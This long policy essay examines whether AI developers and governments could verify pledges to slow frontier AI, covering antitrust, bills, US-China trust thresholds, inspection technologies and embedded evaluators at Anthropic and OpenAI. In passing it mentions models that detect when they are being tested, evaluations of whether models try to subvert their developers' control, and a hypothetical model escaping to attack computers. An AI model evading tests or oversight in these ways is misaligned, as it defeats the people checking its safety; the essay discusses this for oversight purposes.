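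AI companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration accused them of "moat-digging", or protecting themselves from new competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

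Their suspicion is reasonable, since a few leading companies could use a slowdown to protect their prices and market shares. But Ferguson's two requests are compatible, because a developer that sincerely wanted to slow down without falling behind its rivals would want either a law that bound everyone or permission to make an agreement with them.

Most of the Chamber's contributors opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance. Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which tells them whether the department currently intends to challenge it. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing routes give developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A letter would not stop customers from suing for triple damages, though, so it would probably help more with sharing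 test methods than with an agreement to delay products.

### The three proposals before Congress

If the government ordered developers to slow down, they would not need an agreement with one another. Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would go part of the way towards that, but none is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

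The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, so it comes closest of the three to replacing a promise to slow down. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

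Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but it is still unclear what the new Congress will do about AI, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new Congress meets in January, and members will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Trump can also veto what they pass, and he has promised never to stifle AI.

### American and Chinese developers

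No American law can make a Chinese developer keep a promise to an American one, and Chinese law offers a Chinese developer little help against an American one. The AI Act is a partial exception, because it covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market. But the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe, and an American or Chinese developer can keep its most advanced model off the European market.

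Chinese companies have made safety pledges too. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 under its earlier name, Zhipu AI. That December, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous flaws, protect data and be more open about their work. These commitments resemble those American companies made to the White House in 2023 and set no level of risk at which a company must stop.

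The Chinese government can restrain its own developers. Since August 2023, its rules on generative AI have required many services offered to the public to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules mostly govern the content these services produce. To rely on a Chinese developer's safety pledge, an American company would also have to trust the Chinese government to enforce it when breaking it might give China the lead. A Chinese company relying on an American pledge would have to trust Washington in the same way.

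Amodei concludes that American developers can slow down only as far as their lead allows. If democracies slow down by more than that, he argues in a passage quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Chinese projects that have not slowed down will overtake them and create a serious national security risk. Suppose the lead is eight months and American developers halve their speed. A Chinese developer working at the old American pace will catch up after 16 months, by which time the Americans will have gained eight months for safety work.

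The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this is far too little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. The group estimates from its model that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Even the 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei wants in law would delay AI that can replace the best human AI researchers by only about two months.

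Lifland recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China proved determined to race, the United States would resume research, moving as slowly as it could without losing the race. The pause would be a credible signal, because a government that only wanted China to slow down would be reluctant to give up its own lead. The plan also limits how much the United States would lose if the signal failed. But American officials might disagree about when China had shown that it was determined to race, and a Chinese government that intended to race could prolong the talks.

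Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's lead in months understates its advantage. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over more research, computing power will increasingly determine how many AI systems a country can run as researchers and how many experiments they can do. A country with that advantage could slow down now and still expect to outpace its rival later.

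Parrack's argument depends on the advantage lasting, and he considers what would happen if export controls failed. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted shipments of the chip concerned. Still, the approvals show that a policy decision in Washington could shrink the advantage.

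Attempts to protect the lead may also make cooperation with China harder. In his first essay, Amodei proposed coordinating with China on safety but also asked Washington not to sell it powerful chips or chip-making equipment. Two days after the essay appeared, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry had rejected the plan. Amodei wants the controls partly so that American companies can be careful without losing their lead, but from Beijing they look like an attempt to keep China permanently behind. This comes close to Herz's dilemma, since a measure that makes one side feel safe enough to slow down gives the other a reason to speed up.

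The two governments have agreed on one modest step, a hotline for reporting incidents, which the White House announced during a Chinese state visit to Washington in September 2026. Amodei welcomed it in his November essay. The hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if a model escaped in one country and attacked computers in the other. It does not commit either government to slow down, and a government that used it to warn of a new danger would still have to persuade the other that the warning was not a trick.

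### Whether a race between states is a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that an agreement between the United States and China is more achievable than it looks. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival.

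Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished. If AI improved fast enough to give its owner a decisive advantage, it would also be especially hard to control. Even if the winner kept control, the few people running the system could dominate their own country, which might end the democracy they had meant to protect.

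They call the result a trust dilemma. As in Rousseau's stag hunt, each state would hold back if it were sure the other would. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

By the formula given earlier, these numbers imply a very low trust threshold of (1 − 0) / ((10 − 2) + (1 − 0)), or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman don't calculate it, but they argue that the worse a race would be compared with mutual restraint, the less certain each side has to be of the other, so even imperfect verification could be enough. They doubt that a public promise could give the same assurance, because no realistic penalty for breaking it would matter to a state that thought its survival was at stake.

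The weak point is the governments' own estimate of how dangerous a race would be. In another of the paper's examples, the United States is 90% confident that it could control superintelligence and sees a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. It considers losing control and Chinese domination equally bad. Racing then carries a 10% chance of disaster and holding back a 20% chance, so the United States races. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too.

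The two examples in the same paper therefore put the required trust at about 11% and 90%. Katzke and Futerman would answer that the second example counts only the danger of losing control. If war and the concentration of power raised the total chance of disaster from racing to 50%, the required trust would also fall to 50%. But both governments would have to believe this. A president who describes the competition with China as a race with no second place probably does not, and Chinese leaders who believed it would still have to consider what he might do.

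Katzke and Futerman are also confident that each side could recognise a forbidden project, because it would need enormous data centres and would differ from most civilian AI work. This may be harder than they expect, because commercial developers also train their most powerful models in enormous data centres, and they both sell these models and use them to build the next ones. Inspectors would have to tell an ordinary product from a step towards superintelligence, and a country might refuse to let them in if the inspection would reveal too much about either.

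## What verification must show before a rival can rely on a pledge

Katzke and Futerman think even imperfect verification could keep two states from racing. Verification means any way for someone other than the developer to find out whether the developer is keeping its pledge. How good verification has to be depends on how much cheating would harm the other side, and how likely and how soon that side would discover it.

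### How detection lowers the trust threshold

In an earlier example, a developer that a betrayal would ruin had to be 80% sure of its rival before it could hold back. Its payoff was 3 if both held back, 2 if only the rival did, 1 if both raced, and −3 if it alone held back. Now let d be the chance that it discovers cheating in time to respond, and suppose that both then race. If the rival cheats, the developer gets 1 with probability d and −3 otherwise, so its expected loss from misplaced trust falls from 4 to 4(1 − d). It still gives up 1 unit if it races against a rival that would have kept its word. The threshold becomes

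4(1 − d) / (1 + 4(1 − d)).

When d, the chance of detecting a breach, is zero, the threshold is still 0.8. It falls to 0.5 when d is 0.75, and to about 0.29 when d is 0.9. A developer needs better detection if it trusts its rival less. If it thinks the rival is only 20% likely to keep its word, it needs to catch about 94% of breaches.

Detection can also keep a rival honest. Suppose that racing alone is worth 4 to the rival and mutual restraint is worth 3, so the rival is tempted to cheat. If the other side catches it in time, it gets only 1. When the chance of being caught is d, cheating is worth 4 − 3d on average, which is no better than restraint once d is at least one third. If two developers with these payoffs each have at least a one-in-three chance of catching the other in time, each does best to keep its word as long as the other does, as in Rousseau's stag hunt. If racing alone were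 worth more, detection would have to be better. At a value of 10, for example, d would have to be at least 78%.

These figures assume that the developer always acts on what it finds, and that the checks cost nothing, reveal no secrets and never raise a false alarm about an honest rival. Suppose 10% of honest rivals set off a false alarm, and both developers then raced. With d at 0.9, the threshold would rise from 0.29 to 0.33. If half of all honest rivals set off a false alarm, the developer would gain nothing by holding back, however honest its rival was.

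The formula also makes the threshold too high by assuming that the rival would never catch the developer cheating. If each is equally good at catching the other, secret racing is worth less to both, and the threshold when d is 0.75 falls from 0.5 to about 0.36.

The formula's most important assumption is that a developer that catches a cheat does so early enough to be no worse off than if both had raced from the start. If it instead discovers every breach, but so late that it ends up with −1, the threshold is 0.67, the same as if it had caught only half of all breaches promptly.

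Verification therefore has to catch a cheat before its lead grows too large to close. A rival that trains in secret for three months gains those three months plus the time the other developer needs to restart. If better models speed up the rival's research, each extra month of secrecy is worth more than the last. An annual audit could be enough to check a promise to publish reports, but it would be useless for checking a promised six-week delay.

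### What inspectors would learn besides cheating

States that want to limit their weapons have rarely agreed to inspect each other, even though detection helps so much. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain this, because a state could end that fear by letting inspectors in. Inspections are a problem because inspectors see more than the weapons they came to look for.

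Inspections under an arms control agreement must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more openness than is safe, no agreement is possible. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and even if the inspections were imperfect. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both sides can arm, as two AI developers can.

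Their clearest case is Iraq between the Gulf War and the invasion of 2003. Iraq obstructed inspectors mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but American officials took its obstruction as a sign that it was hiding something. Rivals could make the same mistake about a developer that turns inspectors away to protect a trade secret.

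Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without needing inspections, because the ships took years to build and were hard to hide. They reached no agreement on aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Only inspectors could have verified such a limit, and Britain did not want them to discover how low its military stocks had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called "the bareness of the cupboard".

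An AI developer's most valuable secret may be its model weights, because a rival that copied them would have the finished model. Inspectors usually don't need the weights, since they can test a model without holding a copy and can confirm that a data centre is idle without seeing any model. Training methods are harder to protect, because an inspector who has to judge whether a training run is allowed may need to read the code and could easily remember a good idea from it. Even a simple check may reveal product plans. A developer that proves when its next training run will start also tells its competitors roughly when to expect its next model, and sharing such plans could create antitrust problems.

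An inspection that catches fewer breaches can be better if it exposes fewer of the developer's secrets. Suppose that inspections catch 90% of breaches but expose methods worth half a unit to the developer, whether or not its rival is honest. The developer's trust threshold is then about 0.64. An inspection that catches only 75% of breaches but exposes nothing would lower the threshold to 0.5. If the exposed secrets are worth more than 1 unit, the developer would rather race in secret even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. The developers with the best methods have the most to lose from inspections, and their restraint matters most to everyone else.

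In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces, but AI inspectors might need to see algorithms, training data and how a country uses its models, which could reveal military weaknesses and industrial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore recommend that leading states and companies agree on ways to tell military AI systems from civilian ones, for example by running them on different hardware.

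Their argument mainly concerns military uses, but it also applies to a pledge to slow down, because the same data centre can serve customers and train the next model.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that secrecy is no reason to delay a slowdown. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, code and records of computing use, question staff and visit data centres, but could not change anything. Companies already record most of this information for their own purposes. Their secrets also leak through departing employees, published research and spies, so inspectors would supposedly reveal little that a rival state could not get anyway.

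These inspectors could probably detect most large violations at the sites they visited without new technology. But the argument about leaks goes too far, because a spy may steal part of a training method, while an inspector with access to every code repository could legally read all of it as soon as it was written.

Coe and Vaynman suggest giving access to a third party that reports only whether both sides are keeping the agreement. Both sides then have to trust the third party to be impartial and to keep out spies. Two American companies could find such a party more easily than the American and Chinese governments could. Embedded evaluators already do some of this work.

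### A treaty without inspections and a treaty with them

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviets had signed the treaty but secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, partly inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

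In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their land-based missiles of intermediate range. Satellites could not reliably track these missiles, because they were small and travelled on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them at its own sites.

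The negotiators settled on narrower inspections. Coe and Vaynman describe an American proposal to monitor a single missile factory with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the Americans thought the inspections were good enough. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

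The Soviet Union was destroying the missiles banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in the same years that it was secretly breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, so its leaders' general honesty cannot explain why it kept one pledge and broke the other. Inspections are a more likely explanation, though the missiles may also have mattered less to Moscow. When inspections end before the pledge does, the other side has to rely on trust again. The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty.

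A sensor like the one in the factory could report whether a data centre's chips were training a model without revealing which model or how. The largest data centres are also at least as hard to hide as missile factories.

A crushed missile can't be launched, but a developer can delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. A data centre can also serve customers in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon, much as a laboratory can use the same equipment for vaccines and for weapons. Inspectors can count chips much as they counted missiles, but checking what the chips are used for is closer to the problem of verifying a ban on biological weapons.

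### Which pledges outsiders can check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that outsiders have to confirm both that a developer is using its declared computing power as it claims and that it is not secretly using more, in either known or hidden data centres. They describe six largely independent ways to do this: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

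Several imperfect checks can work well together. Two independent checks that each catch half of all breaches will together catch three quarters. But a cheat will look for the breach least likely to be caught. If sensors catch 99% of secret training in known data centres, but intelligence agencies find only 40% of hidden data centres in time, a cheat will use a hidden one. Then d is 0.4, and the trust threshold in the first example is about 0.71.

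Most methods that rely on people are available now, but the technical ones are not. IFP, an American think tank, reported in August 2026 that none of the technologies it described was mature and that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide were working in the field. Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that the ones a treaty would most need were the least mature. Meters built into AI chips, for example, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. IFP thinks enforcement within one country may need no new technology, because a government can threaten legal action against companies that cheat. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore check each other's pledges, with help from a regulator, long before American and Chinese developers could.

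The table lists five kinds of pledge, from the easiest to the hardest to check.

| Pledge | Best available check | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a model before release | An outside tester examines it | In use | The released model may differ from the tested one |
| Limit total computing power | Chip sales, billing and electricity records | Usable for rough totals | Hidden or scattered chips |
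| Delay a training run | Sensors and spot checks, backed by whistleblowers | Early prototypes; whistleblowing possible now | Permitted training can hide forbidden training |
| Limit internal use of models | Automatic review of what the models are doing | Companies can do it, but outsiders can't confirm that it covers everything | Running a model takes few chips |
| Devote effort to safety | Records and signed statements by staff | Usable but weak | No clear line between safety and other work |

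**Tests before release.** Everyone can see when a developer releases a model, so rivals only need a trustworthy outsider to confirm that the developer tested it first. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests models before release by agreement with developers. A developer could still release a different version from the one it submitted. The tester can repeat some tests on the public version, but Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might recognise the tests and fake the results. Some models also detect when they are being tested, which makes good results less reassuring. Testing before release also comes too late to prevent harm from a model the developer already uses internally.

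**Computing power.** Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and cloud providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Ansari rates these records as usable today. AI Frontiers suggests comparing chip makers' sales with the computing power developers declare, and checking the result against satellite images and electricity use. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would limit the number of operations in a training run and track chips to verify the limit.

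Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own figures without an independent technical check. A developer could also split a training run between several cloud providers or use its own chips.

Limits on computing power may also become less useful. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that more actors will be able to break an agreement if dangerous capabilities come to need less computing power. Research is already hard to limit in this way. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a finding that developing about half of the new methods behind two well-known models took the equivalent of fewer than eight advanced chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

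**A delayed training run.** *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on showing that chips are not being used for large training runs, because nobody understands the dangers well enough to write a rule against dangerous development itself. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested one way to do this, using a current sensor attached to the power supply of one AI chip. A program trained on recordings of the chip idling and running a model then flagged anything that looked different.

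The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with ordinary use, taking a median of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in almost nine hours of permitted work. Earlier detectors had learned from examples of training, and one caught only 43% of training that used an unfamiliar disguise.

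The recordings of permitted work are the method's weak point. If inspectors forget to record a permitted activity, they will probably notice, because the program usually raises alarms whenever that activity occurs. But if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording, the program may later miss hidden training. When Kimpson mixed 18 samples of training into the 340 samples that set the alarm level, the program missed one kind of hidden training completely. The experiment also used a single chip and a small model, and did not include an operator that adapted its tricks to the program.

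Anthropic's six-week delay would be harder to verify than a complete halt, because Anthropic postponed pretraining but could keep training its existing models in other ways. The recordings of permitted work would have to include that training, so the program might miss a secret pretraining run. Kimpson's experiment did not test whether the program could distinguish one kind of training from another.

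Spot checks might help. Inspectors could automatically rerun a small sample of a data centre's declared work and see whether the results match. If the declared work is genuine and accounts for all the computing time, no time is left for a secret run. Baker and colleagues think these checks still need better ways to detect fake code and data, and probably separate computers that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture a cluster's network traffic for later checks, but the design is only schematic.

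Until such tools work, employees are probably the best check on a delayed run, since a large run is hard to hide from the people who operate the data centre. Scher recommends secure reporting channels and strong incentives for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme could expose a secret run early, but only if somebody who knows about the run is willing to report it.

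Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones is much harder for a rival to check. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, and the model's public release does not show how its developer used it beforehand. Scher suggests screening users' requests and models' outputs for forbidden research. Many companies already screen for other prohibited uses and could easily add this one, but they would find it difficult to prove to outsiders that the screening covered every copy of every model. *Beyond Training* (2026) assesses 20 ways to govern models in use, including cryptographic signatures on the requests that models send to other software. These signatures would make the record harder to alter later, but they would not reveal a copy running on unmonitored chips.

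Inspectors would also have to be quick. If they review the records every three months, the developer may have used the new model for the whole 14 days and trained its successor on the results before anyone notices. Whistleblowers may be less help, because fewer people will know what a model is working on when AI systems do most of the research.

**Effort spent on safety.** Pledges about effort are the hardest to check, as OpenAI's promise to spend a fifth of its computing power on safety shows. Even if every chip had a perfect meter, somebody would still have to decide which work counted as safety. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to rules about measurable properties of models, data and code, which do not include effort.

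Scher's proposals for monitoring research include keeping records that inspectors can request, and having at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that the company is complying. Developers could use both for promises about safety work, although Scher admits that signed statements would do little against a highly competent cheat. The statements would work better if signing a false one were a crime, as it is for American executives who certify their company's accounts. But an employee can honestly certify that 100 colleagues work on safety without knowing whether their work makes the next model any safer.

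A developer that wants rivals to rely on its pledge could therefore make a narrower one. Instead of promising a fifth of its computing power for safety, it could promise not to train any model at a particular data centre before a certain date, and let outsiders install sensors there. Its rivals would learn less about how much it cares about safety, but they could find out within days if it broke the pledge.

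## Outside evaluators inside the labs, and shared measures of capability

The sensors that might one day verify a slowdown are still prototypes, but outsiders already work inside Anthropic and have agreements to work inside OpenAI. In his September essay, Amodei asked every frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. They would report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. He called this the key step towards being able to verify any promise to slow down, and Altman promised that day that OpenAI would take it too.

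Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which originated much earlier in development. Promises to slow down also concern those earlier stages, so a tester who receives only the finished model can't check those promises.

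### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members can use almost the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, and they have company hardware and a place to work, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes. But Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

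METR had less freedom before. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit its September summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, though the company redacted nothing. METR has also been willing to criticise Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that one section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the section relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

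Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and names four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's control over them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's part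 looks much like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also read selected tests, many records of earlier training runs and OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

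Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. OpenAI presents it as fulfilling the White House accord, and Mowshowitz points out that the company did not mention Altman's stronger promise. That promise was a safety pledge, and two months later OpenAI had delivered only part of it. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, so OpenAI may still deliver the rest.

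| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, records and staff, agreed with each assessor |
| Duration | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Who chooses them | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Who pays | METR lives on donations | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
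| Control over publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays |
| Main subject | Risk, and how far AI is speeding up research | How models behave, and whether OpenAI would notice misbehaviour |

METR does not depend on either company for money, and its *Updates* records funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it depends on both for access, and a developer that disliked its findings could invite a more lenient evaluator next time. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports experts' concern that both companies choose who reviews them.

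METR's work at Anthropic comes closer to checking a pledge than OpenAI's pilots do. METR tested Anthropic's claim that its models had not yet crossed a threshold in the company's safety policy. OpenAI's assessors will study models and the systems that monitor them. If Apollo Research finds no sign of subversion, rivals will have some reason to think OpenAI's models are safer than feared, but they won't know whether OpenAI has postponed a training run.

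Google, Meta and xAI had apparently announced nothing comparable by early December. The accord they signed calls for an outside auditor but not an embedded one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot in which Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, but not xAI, each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The companies approved which confidential details METR could make public. For a competitor, the pilot had an advantage over the present schemes, because one evaluator examined four rivals at about the same time.

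### How far evaluators resemble bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, and Anthropic made the same comparison when it announced METR's access. Their daily work is similar. American regulators keep resident examiners at the largest banks to read internal documents and question managers.

But a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Federal law lets them inspect all its affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing them is a crime. If they find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its executives. METR has no such powers. If it discovered that Anthropic had broken a pledge, it could tell the company's managers and publish what its agreement with the company allowed.

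Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some laboratory staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to turn down the audit.

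The criticism is right about authority, but legal powers do not guarantee a good result. Federal Reserve supervisors had identified many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it failed in March 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Independence also does not depend only on who pays. The Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded mainly by fees from those banks, but they cannot switch to a friendlier supervisor whenever they dislike its findings.

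The comparison also leaves out how inspectors' findings help competitors. Bank examiners keep their findings confidential, and a bank normally may not publish its own rating, so other banks rely on the regulator to act on what it finds. AI developers have no regulator with comparable powers over their rivals' pledges, so evaluators can help them only through what they publish.

### What a competitor learns from a published report

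Anthropic's August risk report shows how an outside evaluator can help. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the speedup did exceed that factor. A competitor that read only the public version would have missed this doubt, which became public because the evaluator METR had read both.

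METR also published its own estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible reason, but competitors would have needed the same information to check METR's judgement.

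Competitors could at least tell that material was missing, because METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted some and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

A competitor gains something from knowing about redactions, even if it never learns what they hide. Suppose it thinks a developer is 50% likely to be keeping a pledge. Developers that keep their pledges have evidence redacted in 60% of reports, because they have trade secrets, and those that break them do so in 80%. A report without redactions would raise the competitor's estimate to about 67%, while one with redactions would lower it to about 43%. If evaluators could not mention redactions, the two reports would look alike and the estimate would stay at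 50%. (These percentages are only illustrative.)

Even so, a competitor usually can't tell whether a gap hides a broken promise or a clever training method. Reuters' sources said the information that companies most want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. An evaluator can help by stating whether the hidden evidence supports its conclusion, but competitors then have to trust the evaluator.

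OpenAI's terms leave other gaps. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Readers therefore cannot tell from its public report whether it found anything alarming in those models. Apollo Research may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, which is useful protection as long as Apollo can recognise when that is the reason for a request.

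Fear of leaks also makes the companies harder to compare. Reuters reports that they discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The worry has some basis, since METR had two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. But two companies that want to slow down together need someone who can see both sets of plans. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might be able to do this with separate teams that report only whether each company is keeping its word.

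Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that verification should come first. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to confirm or disprove. Evaluators should therefore focus on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Competitors would benefit directly, because they learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, and legal and social obstacles make private exchanges difficult. The argument is persuasive for broad claims that a model is safe. But a promise not to begin a training run before January is much more precise, and an evaluator could check it without settling how dangerous the model would be.

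### Limits set by perplexity

Two developers that agree to slow down also need a common way to measure how far each has advanced. OpenAI suggested perplexity as the measure for its proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The idea came from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the words that actually came next. If a text has N words and the model gave the correct ones probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

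perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

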